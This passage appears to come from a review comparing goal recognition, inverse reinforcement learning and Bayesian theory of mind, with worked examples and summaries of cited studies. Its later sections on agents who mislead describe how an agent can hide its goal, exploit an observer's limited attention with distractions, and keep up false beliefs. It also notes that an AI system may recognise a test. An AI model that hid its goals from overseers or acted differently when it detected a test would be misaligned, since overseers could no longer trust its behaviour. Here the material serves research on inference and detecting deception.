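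The shortcut also saves much computation. Ziebart and colleagues could add up the routes on a road network, but a planning problem with 100 yes-or-no facts has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, far too many for that method. A planning program can often find one efficient plan without visiting most of them. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) falls between these two approaches. It samples plans for each goal and compares the observations with the resulting distribution. If the samples followed the Boltzmann rule, about half of the plans sampled for tea would start to the left, so the result would reflect the number of routes without listing them all.

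Adding up all the routes isn't always better, as the earlier pond example showed. If the colleague thinks of the three ways to the kettle as one, counting them once brings the maximum entropy model's estimate to 73 per cent as well. The library has the same weakness. If its author had entered "go left" as a single recipe for tea, the turn wouldn't help distinguish tea from coffee, and coffee would stay at 50 per cent.

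An observer could find out which model fits her by recording her first turn on days when the drink is known. Ramírez and Geffner's formula implies that the percentage of coffee trips that start to the left and the percentage of tea trips that do so add up to 100 for any β. The maximum entropy model implies a total above 100, about 126 when β is 1.

These differences don't follow the boundaries between the fields. Without discounting, the action-based likelihood in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL compares the best route after a left turn with the best route after a right turn, so it also gives 73 per cent. But if the three left-hand routes to tea began at three separate doors, it would treat them as three actions and give 58 per cent. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) calls this dependence on where choices branch "label bias".

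### Adding a false belief

So far the observer has assumed that the colleague knows the building. Suppose instead that there is a 20 per cent chance, whichever drink she wants, that she has the cheapest routes to tea the wrong way round and believes that the best one on the left costs 3 and the one on the right costs 4. Bayesian theory of mind treats each combination of drink and belief as a hypothesis and works out her plan from what she believes. With the cost-difference likelihood, the calculation is:

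| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of left | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 50% | 73% | 0.366 | 67% |
| Tea, true belief | 40% | 27% | 0.108 | 20% |
| Tea, false belief | 10% | 73% | 0.073 | 13% |

The coffee row covers both beliefs because a mistake about the way to the kettle doesn't affect a walk to the coffee machine. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses nearly the same likelihood. It applies the Boltzmann rule to the estimated cost of the best plan from the situation the agent believes it is in, and infers goals and beliefs together.

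The probability that she wants coffee falls from 73 to 67 per cent because a left turn is now less surprising from someone who wants tea. Some tea drinkers would turn left because they are mistaken about the routes, which raises the overall chance of a left turn on the way to tea from 27 to 36 per cent. If she does want tea, her left turn also doubles the probability that she is mistaken about the routes, from 20 to 40 per cent. An observer who considers only goals would attribute that turn to chance and expect her to turn right the next time she wants tea, while one who also considers beliefs would expect her to repeat the mistake unless somebody tells her about the other route.

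An observer can both allow for false beliefs and add up the routes. If the mistaken colleague thinks that one of the three left-hand routes costs 3 and that all the others cost 4, the posteriors are 56 per cent for coffee, 32 for tea with a true belief and 13 for tea with a false one. In this example, adding up the routes changes the probability of coffee more than allowing for false beliefs does. The sizes of the changes depend on invented costs and priors, but the example shows that the results of two programs from the same field can differ more than those of two programs from different fields.

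### What each method is for

The methods differ more consistently in what they infer and what they need to know. The table describes their usual forms.

| | Plan and goal recognition | Inverse reinforcement learning | Bayesian theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer infers | A goal, or the plans behind the actions | A reward function | Desires and beliefs together |
| Data needed | Part of one sequence of actions, a list of goals, and a plan library or a description of the possible actions | Usually many complete sequences, and the effects of each action | One or a few short episodes, and what the agent could see at each point |
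| Agent model | Random choice among the next steps, or the Boltzmann rule applied to the cheapest plans | An optimal policy, or the Boltzmann rule applied to actions or paths | The Boltzmann rule applied to actions that the agent plans from her own beliefs |
| Treatment of beliefs | The agent knows the situation | The agent knows the situation and the effects of her actions | Beliefs are part of the hypothesis and may be false |
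| Main use of the result | To predict the next step, or to help or stop the agent | To predict behaviour in new surroundings, or to train a machine | To model how people understand each other |

Every column has exceptions. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, mention Martha Pollack's 1986 model of plan inference, which already distinguished the agent's beliefs from the observer's. They also list several IRL methods for agents who cannot see the whole situation.

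The difference in data is partly one of timing, since goal recognition can also learn from complete demonstrations in advance, as in the method of Elhadad and colleagues. An observer could use all three methods on the same colleague. The costs of her routes, 3 and 4, were given in the example, but IRL could estimate them from a few months of her walks, and might show that she minds the stairs more than the distance. Plan recognition could then use those costs to guess which drink she wants this morning, and theory of mind could explain why someone who evidently wants tea is taking the longer route.

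### Is theory of mind inverse reinforcement learning?

Since the three methods share a formula, some researchers have proposed that two of them are the same thing. Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, reviews the idea as an account of how people understand one another. He imagines someone who waits in a coffee shop for a friend who doesn't come. She may have been distracted or have mixed up the date, but then the person remembers that the shop has a second branch, next to her office, and concludes that she is probably sitting there. Ruiz-Serra and Harré take up the idea as a way to build machines that can do this. The argument has four premises:

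1. People understand others by assuming that they try to maximise their rewards and minimise their costs.
2. A person's desires correspond to a reward function.
3. A person's beliefs correspond to the model of the world that an agent in reinforcement learning plans with.
4. People infer mental states by running this model of the agent backwards, from her actions to her rewards and her model of the world.

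If all four are true, theory of mind is a form of IRL.

In some of the studies that support the first premise, even children infer other people's preferences and knowledge by assuming that they weigh rewards against costs. But people also know that others forget things, lose patience and overlook solutions that seem obvious afterwards. Jara-Ettinger considers this perhaps the greatest challenge to the proposal, because IRL assumes that everyone with the same beliefs and desires chooses in the same way. A defender can reply that the agent model may differ from person to person. Ruiz-Serra and Harré suggest that an observer could refine a separate model of each individual over repeated encounters. This reply preserves the premise but weakens it, because "tries to maximise reward" then includes agents who do so badly and in different ways.

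The second premise is a problem because desires have a structure that a list of numbers does not show. Jara-Ettinger gives the examples of someone who enjoys coffee only after eating, and someone who likes coffee with sugar but neither of them alone. Many IRL methods use weighted sums of features, but a weighted sum of coffee and sugar cannot represent the second desire. If each is worth nothing alone, both weights are zero, and so is the value of the two together. The observer can add "coffee with sugar" as a separate feature, and can include in each state whether the person has eaten. A reward function can then represent both desires, but somebody has to think of the right features first, and the observer still can't tell from the numbers why the person has those desires. Jara-Ettinger points to models that address this by describing a desire as a logical combination of simpler ones and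 deriving the reward function from that description. The observer then infers the description as well as the numbers.

Researchers also disagree about what a reward function corresponds to. Jara-Ettinger notes that it represents a person's goals in some models, her desires in others, and in others intentions that hold only in a particular context. Ruiz-Serra and Harré equate rewards with desires and identify intentions with the policy, which leads from desires and beliefs to actions. On that reading, the colleague desires coffee and intends to turn left.

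The usual model of an agent's beliefs assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, and just 20 yes-or-no facts give more than a million states. People attribute beliefs much more selectively. In another of Jara-Ettinger's examples, Sally takes a sip from a coffee cup and spits it out, and an onlooker concludes that she didn't know there was leftover wine in it. The onlooker doesn't consider whether she knows she is standing up or what she thinks the speed of sound is. Jara-Ettinger suggests that an observer could start by assuming that the agent shares the observer's beliefs, then consider only the differences that matter. The coffee-and-tea example did this by allowing the colleague to be wrong about a single fact. This reply makes the third premise more plausible, although the observer still has to decide which differences to consider.

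Ruiz-Serra and Harré distinguish beliefs about the current state, such as whether there is any milk left, from beliefs about the effects of actions, such as whether the lift is faster than the stairs. Several IRL methods infer the second kind. One of these methods starts with tasks where the agent's rewards are known, so that any odd behaviour must come from her beliefs. It then uses what those tasks reveal about her beliefs to infer her rewards in other tasks.

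Systems that infer mental states without inferring a reward function offer an alternative to the fourth premise. One is ToMnet, a neural network published in 2018. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it copes with larger problems by meta-learning, which means learning from many tasks how to learn a new one quickly, and that it recovers no explicit reward function. People might likewise learn to go directly from actions to mental states. Jara-Ettinger replies that such learning takes far too much data. He cites a deep-learning system that needed 32 million examples to infer goals as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant would have to see almost 175,000 labelled examples a day to reach that number by the same age. *Learning from other minds* adds that people can draw flexible inferences from a single observation, and argues that they must therefore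 have a model of how mental states cause actions. Both arguments count against learning from examples alone, but neither shows that people's model is one of reward maximisation, or that people work backwards through all of it from actions to mental states. Jara-Ettinger himself thinks that theory of mind may succeed because it only approximates how people really choose.

Whether the conclusion follows also depends on what counts as IRL. On Russell's original definition, inferring that the colleague is wrong about the routes isn't IRL, because it concerns her beliefs about the building, not her reward function. Jara-Ettinger defines IRL more broadly as inferring both the reward function and the agent's model of the world, which makes the conclusion much easier to reach. Even this definition is too narrow for some cases. Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe a model of strategic games, published by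 Yoshida, Dolan and Friston in 2008, in which everyone already knows the rewards and a player has to infer how many steps ahead the other player reasons about her.

The broad definition also covers more than theory of mind. Ruiz-Serra and Harré classify the goal-only models of Baker and colleagues as a special case of IRL, in which every state except the goal has the same reward. Ramírez and Geffner's goal recognition also qualifies, because each goal on their list amounts to a reward function that penalises the agent for every action until she reaches it. If IRL means inferring from actions what an approximately rational agent wants and believes, then all three fields practise it, apart from the plan-library programs, whose agents don't maximise anything. The claim is correct in that the fields can borrow each other's algorithms, but a psychologist would still need to find out which hypotheses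 people consider and how they choose among them.

### A method that combines the two

*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) combines the two approaches in a setting that needs both. An observer watches a team and tries to infer each member's reward function. The members don't know each other's aims, so they work them out while they act, and each acts on what she thinks the others want. Most earlier methods assumed that all members knew each other's reward functions from the start.

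In the method's first phase, the observer reconstructs what each member could have concluded about her teammate. It starts from a short list of reward functions, called profiles, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each of the teammate's actions. In the second phase, the observer applies maximum entropy IRL to each member separately. To predict what a member would do under a candidate reward function, the observer simulates a teammate who behaves according to the profile probabilities that the first phase produced for that point in the task.

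Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated rescue team with a medic and an explorer. Either can search for victims, but only the medic can treat them and call for help, and both must be in the same place to evacuate anyone. The researchers gave the two agents known reward functions, recorded 16 runs of 25 steps, and compared four assumptions about what each agent thought of the other. The table shows the difference between the recorded behaviour and the behaviour the inferred rewards produce, added up over all features, such as the number of searches and evacuations.

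| Assumption about the teammate | Medic | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Always has the true rewards | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Always has the opposite rewards | No stable result | No stable result |
| Inferred from the true, opposite and random profiles | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Inferred from the random, task-only and social-only profiles | 4.5 | 1.3 |

The true rewards score about 2.4 for the medic and 2.3 for the explorer, rather than zero, because the agents act partly at random. The opposite rewards score about 31 and 15. The explorer's results are therefore about as good as they could be, and the differences between them probably mean little. The medic's results are somewhat worse but still far better than the opposite rewards' score.

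The method recovered the behaviour better than it recovered the rewards. The weight for evacuating victims was 0.63 in the medic's true reward function but between 0.25 and 0.28 in the inferred ones, while the weight for waiting was 0.03 in the true function and about 0.25 in the inferred ones. Wu and colleagues consider the weights from the two-phase method very close to those inferred by an observer who knows the teammate's true rewards. That holds for the medic but hardly for the explorer, whose inferred weight for responding to a call was 0.01 when the observer used the teammate's true profile and 0.62 or 0.26 when it used inferred profiles.

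In a further test, the recorded agents did have to learn about each other during the task, and the inferred rewards again reproduced their behaviour closely. However, all the data are simulated, and the lists of profiles were generous. Even the list without the true rewards included their task-related and social parts as separate profiles. Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of profiles is "paramount" and leave open where a good list would come from for human teams.

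The failure with the opposite rewards bears on the claim that theory of mind is IRL. The observer had the right data and a standard IRL algorithm, but could not find stable rewards for the medic while assuming that she expected the explorer to work against her, because calling for help makes no sense if she expects none. Inferring what someone values may therefore require finding out what she believes, including what she believes about other people's aims, and most IRL methods leave that out. Yet in the theory-of-mind phase, the medic infers the explorer's rewards by applying Bayes' rule to a list of reward functions, which is Bayesian IRL with three hypotheses.

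## What is assumed about how the agent plans

Every likelihood depends on a model of the agent, and most methods use the Boltzmann rule. The choice of model matters most when the agent does something odd. The observer may explain the action as a slip, a bad plan, a temptation or a trick, but only if the model allows for that explanation. Each explanation can imply a different goal.

### Random errors

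Under the Boltzmann rule, the agent knows the true value of every option and still sometimes takes a worse one. In the action-based version, mistakes are independent of each other, so a traveller who takes the wrong bus today is no more likely to take it tomorrow than one who took the right bus. This assumption suits an agent whose attention occasionally lapses, but it can give strange results for one who wanders.

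In the earlier airport example, Ramírez and Geffner's formula made the observer more confident of a passenger's gate after she had wandered for no reason. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, prove that this always happens when the wasted effort adds the same cost to every goal. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid follows the best route to one of three goals until it reaches a certain cell, then walks in loops that return it to that cell. With β at 0.1, the probability of the leading goal is 42 per cent on the first visit to the cell, 47 per cent on the second and 48 per cent on the tenth.

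The cause is the 1 in the formula's denominator, 1 + exp(β × Δ). When the cost difference Δ is close to zero, the 1 is about as large as the exponential and weakens the contrast between goals. Loops make Δ large for every goal, so the 1 hardly matters and the contrast grows. A rival formula by Mor Vered and colleagues divides the lowest cost of reaching a goal by the lowest cost of reaching it through the observed places. Loops reduce this ratio least for the goal with the highest initial cost, so the most distant goal eventually ranks as the most likely, wherever the agent is.

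To correct for wandering, the observer needs to recognise it without knowing the goal. Masters and Sardina imagine a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is a waste of effort for two of these dishes but fits the third. Heating the oven is a waste for all three, so it counts as irrational whatever she is making. Their rationality measure puts a number on this:

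RM = the largest value, over all goals G, of c(G) / c(G, O)

Here c(G) is the lowest cost of any plan for the goal, and c(G, O) is the lowest cost of a plan that contains the observed actions. The measure is 1 if the agent is following a lowest-cost plan for at least one goal, and it falls towards zero as she wastes more effort whichever goal she is assumed to have.

Masters and Sardina then replace the likelihood with exp(−β × Δ), which removes the troublesome 1, and set β to the rationality measure raised to a power that the observer chooses. Suppose both gates in the airport example are 20 units from the entrance. If the passenger comes straight to her present position, the measure is 1 and gate 1 has a probability of 88 per cent. If she first wanders for 10 units, the measure is 20/30. With a power of 2, β drops to 0.44 and the probability of gate 1 falls to 71 per cent.

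The change has a larger effect when the agent zigzags between goals. The table gives the leading goal and its probability at five points along such a path.

| Point on the path | Original formula, β = 1 | With the rationality measure |
|---|---|---|
| First | Goal 1, 97% | Goal 1, 98% |
| Second | Goal 3, 98% | Goal 3, 63% |
| Third | Goal 2, 60% | Goal 2, 39% |
| Fourth | Goal 1, over 99% | Goal 1, 60% |
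| Fifth | Goal 3, 61% | Goal 3, 36% |

The repair makes the observer less sure when she has reason to be, which matters if she is about to act on the result. It doesn't make her right more often, because the ranking of the goals is the same in both columns. The fault may also be minor in practice, since *Expecting the unexpected*, a later version of the same work, concedes that the odd results may become noticeable only when the agent is highly irrational. The measure treats all wasted effort alike, so a drunk, a sightseer and a smuggler could get the same score, although an observer who could tell them apart would draw quite different conclusions about where they were going.

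### Agents who plan a few steps ahead

People also make mistakes because they don't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of the earlier puzzle game with locked doors, in which there are three gems and each key works only once. In one episode, the agent wants the blue gem, which lies behind two doors. It uses its only key on the first door, without first collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck. No plan that includes this move can reach the blue gem, so a method that compares the costs of successful plans has to rule out that gem as the goal. A human onlooker would take the same move as evidence that the agent wants the blue gem.

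Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model an agent who makes a short plan, carries it out and then plans again. Each time she needs a plan, she draws a random budget, which is the number of possible situations she will examine before she acts. In their tests, she goes on to another situation with probability 95 per cent and gives up at the second failure to go on, which works out at an average of 38. She searches with a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm that looks first at the most promising situations. The probability that she examines situation *s* next is:

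P(s) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s)) / T)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to *s*, h(s) is her rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and T sets how random the search is. This is the Boltzmann rule again, but applied to which situations she examines rather than which actions she takes. When the budget runs out, she heads for the last situation she examined. If h ignores locked doors, she can easily walk into a dead end.

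The observer has to infer both her goal and her unfinished plans, and there are far too many combinations to list. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the program that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote for this, keeps a sample of hypotheses called particles:

1. The program starts with a number of particles for each goal, all with equal weight and no plan.
2. At each time step, every particle predicts the agent's next action from its plan. If the plan has run out, the program extends it with another short search.
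3. The program multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of what the observer actually saw, given the particle's prediction. It allows for some error in the observations.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the program copies those and drops the weak ones. It can also propose a new goal close to the agent's present position, or a new plan from the point where the old one went wrong, and it accepts or rejects these proposals by a rule like PolicyWalk's.

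The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight that its particles hold. SIPS saves time because it plans only about as far ahead as the agent does. Bayesian IRL must compute the best action in every state, for every goal, before the first observation. For the gem game, that preparation took 3,326 seconds, compared with 3.3 for SIPS.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian IRL. The ordinary version sampled states at random to work out the agent's best actions. The "oracle" version concentrated on the states the agent would later visit, which no real observer could know in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter of the path and after three quarters, and its average time per step.

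| Problem | Goals | SIPS, ¼ / ¾ seen | Ordinary IRL, ¼ / ¾ seen | Oracle IRL, ¼ / ¾ seen | Seconds per step (SIPS / ordinary / oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53% / 67% | 33% / 92% | 42% / 86% | 2.6 / 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 74% / 74% | 33% / 33% | 44% / 80% | 0.9 / 154 / 7 |
| Lettered blocks | 5 | 78% / 91% | 42% / 56% | 73% / 96% | 4.2 / 64 / 2.1 |
| Network intrusion | 20 | 65% / 87% | 5% / 5% | 94% / 100% | 28 / 1,069 / 6 |

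Ordinary IRL did no better than chance on the gems and intrusion problems, because its calculation had not converged after 250,000 iterations. This failure reflects how much computing it needs and is weak evidence about its agent model. The oracle is a fairer comparison for the agent model. SIPS was ahead of it on three of the four problems after a quarter of the path, but the oracle was ahead on all four after three quarters. An agent who commits to a plan reveals a lot in her first few steps, whereas under the Boltzmann rule each step is a new random choice, so evidence builds up slowly.

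The test also favoured SIPS, because the simulated agents either acted optimally or followed SIPS's own agent model with the same settings. On paths by five human players, after seeing three quarters of the path, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time for the gems and 73 per cent for the lettered blocks. Its accuracy was close to that on simulated agents for the gems and somewhat lower for the blocks.

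In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at several points along ten paths. Their average judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the oracle. On one path, the agent picks up a key, sets off, and then turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue gem. When the agent turned back, people changed their guess to the blue gem. The oracle still rated the yellow gem as more likely, because an agent that follows the Boltzmann rule can quite easily undo a step by accident.

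### Wrong goals, wrong plans and wrong moves

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, added two kinds of mistake to this model. At each step, the agent has a small chance of making a move she did not plan and a small chance of confusing her goal with a similar one. The size of an error helps to show which kind it was. Someone who turns back for her keys one step outside the front door may have moved too soon, while someone who turns back at the bus stop had a plan that left them out.

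In one test, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it builds "paer", people immediately conclude that it is trying to spell "pear". The Boltzmann model rates "reap" as more likely, because the agent can get there from "paer" in fewer moves. The model can't represent a spelling mistake, so it treats "paer" as a deliberate step toward another word.

The full model correlated at 0.87 with 18 people's judgments of the gem game and at 0.86 with 27 people's judgments of the blocks. It had the best overall fit in both cases, but simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake. In the gem game, models that allowed only random wrong moves matched people better when the agent made no other kind of mistake. With the blocks, the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on bad plans, perhaps because the agent needed to undo only one or two moves, which look much like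 slips. A separate model of planning therefore seems to help mainly when mistakes last long enough, or do enough damage, that random error explains them poorly.

People could allow for a mistake without being able to identify it. When Alanqary and colleagues asked about the blocks afterwards, participants noticed 70 per cent of the mistakes but correctly identified wrong moves only 20 per cent of the time.

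### Errors in a consistent direction

Random errors in an agent's choices cancel out over a long record, so an observer will still learn what the agent prefers, but a bias remains however long the record is. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A model that treats her choices as her preferences plus some noise will predict her smoking very well but be wrong about what she values.

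Some models of the agent include two departures from rationality, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward *d* steps away is worth 1/(1 + k × d) of its full value, where *k* is the strength of the discounting. If *k* is 1 and a step is one day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 today, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. The discount factor γ in the earlier sections never causes such a reversal, because each extra day of delay shrinks both rewards by the same proportion.

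Suppose a doughnut gives a walker 6 units of pleasure at once and 3 units of regret one step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café gives her nothing at once and 6 units of pleasure one step later. In total, the café is worth twice as much to her. She starts four steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café, on a road that passes the shop. With *k* at 1, the doughnut is initially worth 6/5 − 3/6, or 0.70, and the café 6/7, or 0.86, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 − 3/2, or 4.5, and the café 6/3, or 2, so she goes into the shop.

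Evans and colleagues call this walker naive, because she plans as if she will still want later what she wants now. A sophisticated agent knows that she would give in if she passed the shop, so she may take a longer road that avoids it. An observer who assumes random error has to treat the detour as a mistake, but if the observer's model includes temptation, the detour is good evidence that she prefers the café.

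Including temptation in the model can reverse the inferred preference. Evans and colleagues tested their model on three outings in which the agent eats a doughnut twice and takes the long road to the café once. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model with temptation gives a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café, and a higher one if it assumes that very erratic agents are rare. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54 per cent judged that she preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, this result doesn't establish that most people correct for temptation, but it suggests that many don't simply count choices.

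False beliefs could also explain the long road. If it also leads to a noodle shop that is closed that day, the agent may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. People who saw this version without any background gave explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than ones based on temptation, and the model's inferences matched theirs. Each bias that the observer adds to the agent model brings in new explanations for behaviour that the existing ones already covered. A further problem is whether behaviour can reveal both the bias and the preference.

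### Test data that share the observer's assumptions

Tests of goal recognition can hide a poor agent model if the agents in them plan much as the observer assumes. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general problem. Nearly all recent goal recognisers are tested on Ramírez and Geffner's problems or later ones like them, and planning programs of a single broad type produced the behaviour in both. The problems also ignore that an agent can often reach the same goal by several plans.

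Abdelwahed and colleagues used another kind of planning program to produce five plans for each goal, and counted a recogniser as successful on a goal only if it got a set share of the five right. They tested a well-known recogniser that looks for landmarks, which are facts that must become true on any route to a goal. The table shows how often the goals it selected were correct at three levels of the required share.

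| Share of actions seen | No minimum | At least half of the five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 31% | 13% |
| 50% | 91% | 80% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

Some of this large fall would occur even without planner bias, because the standard is stricter. A recogniser that is right 80 per cent of the time on independent problems gets five in a row right only 33 per cent of the time. The researchers also deleted actions at random from each plan, so the five records differ in what the observer could see as well as in how the agent planned. A fairer test of planner bias would compare these results with those for five records from the original type of planning program. It is more certain that, when few actions are visible, success on one plan for a goal does not reliably predict success on another.

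An observer can learn an agent's habits from her earlier behaviour instead of assuming how she plans, as the method of Elhadad and colleagues does. Besides the grid tests, they used a simulated robot arm that reached for one of four targets, with random noise added to its movements. When only the first 2 per cent of each movement was visible, the version that copies demonstrated actions did best at every noise level and beat a recogniser trained on the task's rewards. This required 150 demonstrations for every target. The method also assumes that the agent's habits stay the same, and so far the researchers have tested it only on biases they designed themselves.

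People may not assume efficiency as consistently as these methods do. Treger and Kaminka (2021), in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, re-examined an experiment in which viewers often recognised the goals of inefficient movements quickly and correctly, and were slower with optimal ones. None of the published algorithms Treger and Kaminka tried could account for this. They suggest that people match what they see to plans they already know and infer the goal from those. Another possibility is that some inefficient movements, such as an exaggerated reach for the salt, make the goal more obvious.

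### Agents who want to be understood

The agent's attitude to being watched also affects the likelihood. One way to cover keyhole, intended and adversarial recognition with a single formula is to add the observer's expected opinion to the Boltzmann rule:

P(action | G) ∝ exp(−β × [cost − w × log Q(G | action)])

Here the cost is the cost of reaching G by way of the action, and Q is the probability that the agent expects the observer to assign to her true goal afterwards. The weight *w* is zero for an agent who doesn't care what the observer infers (keyhole), positive for one who wants to be understood (intended) and negative for one who wants to hide her goal (adversarial).

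The earlier grid with three goals shows the effect. An agent heading for the left or right goal can start upwards or sideways without a detour, but one heading for the middle goal has to start upwards. Suppose that the three goals are equally likely, that the agent never takes a detour, so *w* only affects how she breaks ties, and that her first move is up.

| Agent | Chance of going up if middle | Chance of going up if left or right | Probability of middle after she goes up |
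|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the observer | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Wants to be understood | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Wants to hide her goal | 100% | 100% | 33% |

An agent who wants to be understood would start sideways if she were going left, because that would show her goal immediately. If she steps up instead, she must want the middle goal. An observer learns nothing from the same step if the agent is hiding her goal. An observer who mistakes the first agent in the table for the second will be certain of the middle goal and wrong half of the time.

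Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this idea to rewards in 2016 with cooperative IRL, a game in which a person and a robot get the same reward but only the person knows the reward function. The robot has to learn it from what she does, and she knows that the robot is learning. In ordinary IRL, she demonstrates a task by doing it as well as she can, but in the cooperative game that may not be her best choice. If two places on a map are valuable and she heads straight for the nearer one, the robot learns nothing about the other. She does better to visit both, even though the detour reduces her reward at first, because the robot can then help her more later.

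In cooperative IRL, the probability of a demonstration under a reward function depends on how much it teaches the robot as well as how much reward it earns. A robot that assumes the demonstrator is teaching can also learn from what she leaves out. If she could easily have visited a place and did not, the robot has more reason to think the place is worthless. This inference is a mistake if she was not trying to teach.

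People can also just say what they want. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, studied an observer who watches a person and a robot assistant work together to fetch one of four gems. The person may give an instruction at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The posterior is:

P(G | u, actions) ∝ P(G) × P(u | plan for G) × Π P(action | plan for G)

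A language model gives the probability of the instruction *u* based on the steps the robot would have to carry out under each plan. The observer also takes into account whether the person speaks at all. In the model, a person whose plan needs the robot's help asks for it 95 per cent of the time, and one who needs no help speaks 5 per cent of the time. Any request therefore favours goals whose plans need help by 19 to 1, before the observer considers its content.

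In one scene, the person can reach the green gem alone, and the red gem is closer to a red door than to the blue one. After the request about the blue door, both the model and human viewers rated the yellow and blue gems as the most likely goals from the start. Viewers who saw only the actions were still considering the green gem after 20 steps. Across 20 such scenes, the model's probabilities correlated with people's judgments at 0.97 with instructions and 0.93 without.

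Ying and colleagues treat the person and the robot as a single mind with one plan, and they admit that this leaves the two no reason to talk. They take this shortcut because a full model would have to include what the robot believes about the goal and how the person chooses her words to correct that belief. The model also assumes that the instruction is sincere, so a person who asked for the blue door to mislead an onlooker relying on the model would succeed.

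### Agents who want to mislead

Deception is goal recognition in reverse, because the agent works out what an observer would infer and chooses her actions accordingly. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, call a sequence of observations deceptive if it leaves the agent's real goal no more probable than any other goal on the list. Their informal definition requires only that at least one other goal is at least as probable as the real one. The step up on the grid meets the informal definition when the agent is going left, because an observer who thinks the agent doesn't know she is being watched gives the left goal a probability of 25 per cent and the middle goal 50 per cent.

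Such deception cannot last for ever if the observer follows the standard formula. Masters and Sardina's radius is the distance at which a destination is sure to become the most probable. In the earlier example with destinations L and R, an agent heading for L can hide that fact only until she is 6 units away from it.

Masters and colleagues argue that human observers are easier to fool. They return to the Noisy Walk, in which an agent ends up at goal E, but now the observer uses each posterior as the prior for the next step. On this calculation, goal D is still more probable than E after the agent has arrived at E. This misapplies Bayes' rule, because the likelihood at each step already covers the whole path so far, so the observer counts the early steps repeatedly. But people may well make this error. In an experiment that Masters and colleagues cite, participants settled on a goal too soon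 and stuck to it even when later evidence pointed to a different one.

Their model of a fallible observer adds three weaknesses. Her confidence depends on whether the latest observation fits what she expected, she can attend to only one event at a time, and she gradually forgets what she has seen. A deceiver can exploit her limited attention with a distraction, and may put extra effort into making it more conspicuous. The model thus describes how an agent could maintain an observer's false belief even while acting in plain view, though the calculation alone doesn't show that people would be deceived.

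Masters and Sardina suggest that a low rationality measure could warn an observer that an agent is wasting effort to deceive. It would catch an agent who zigzags between goals, but not one who goes up on her way to the left goal, because her route takes no extra effort and her score is a perfect 1.

A more cautious observer can leave open which kind of agent she is watching. She may have to do this when a person suspects a camera or an AI system may have recognised a test. If she starts by treating the three kinds in the table as equally likely, a step up gives the middle goal a probability of 50 per cent, the same as if she had assumed that the agent was ignoring her. The step also raises the probability that the agent is hiding its goal from 33 to 50 per cent, because an agent that hides its goal is the most likely to go up.

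## Where the candidate explanations come from

Plan recognition, inverse reinforcement learning and Bayesian theory of mind usually weigh hypotheses chosen in advance, such as a list of goals, a plan library or a family of reward functions. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among those hypotheses, so if the true one is missing, the observer can become confident in a false one.

Suppose an observer thinks that a colleague is going to the coffee machine, the kettle or the printer, each with probability 1/3. In fact she has cut her finger and is going to the first-aid box. She passes five junctions and chooses between two routes at each. Every time, she takes a route that someone going to the coffee machine would take with probability 20 per cent, someone going to the kettle with probability 10 per cent and someone going to the printer with probability 5 per cent. Over the five junctions,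 the likelihood is 0.00032 for the coffee machine, 0.00001 for the kettle and far less for the printer, so the posterior probability of the coffee machine is 97 per cent.

The likelihoods, unlike the posterior, show that coffee is merely the least bad of the three explanations. Coffee gives her route a probability of 1 in 3,125, while someone who tossed a coin at every junction would take it one time in 32. The observer can therefore add a hypothesis, "something else", under which she is equally likely to go either way at each junction. Even with a prior of only 10 per cent, this hypothesis ends up with a posterior of 97 per cent, and coffee's falls to 3. But "something else" doesn't predict where she is going. And if the first-aid box hung beside the coffee machine, adding "something else" wouldn't help, because coffee would predict every turn correctly.

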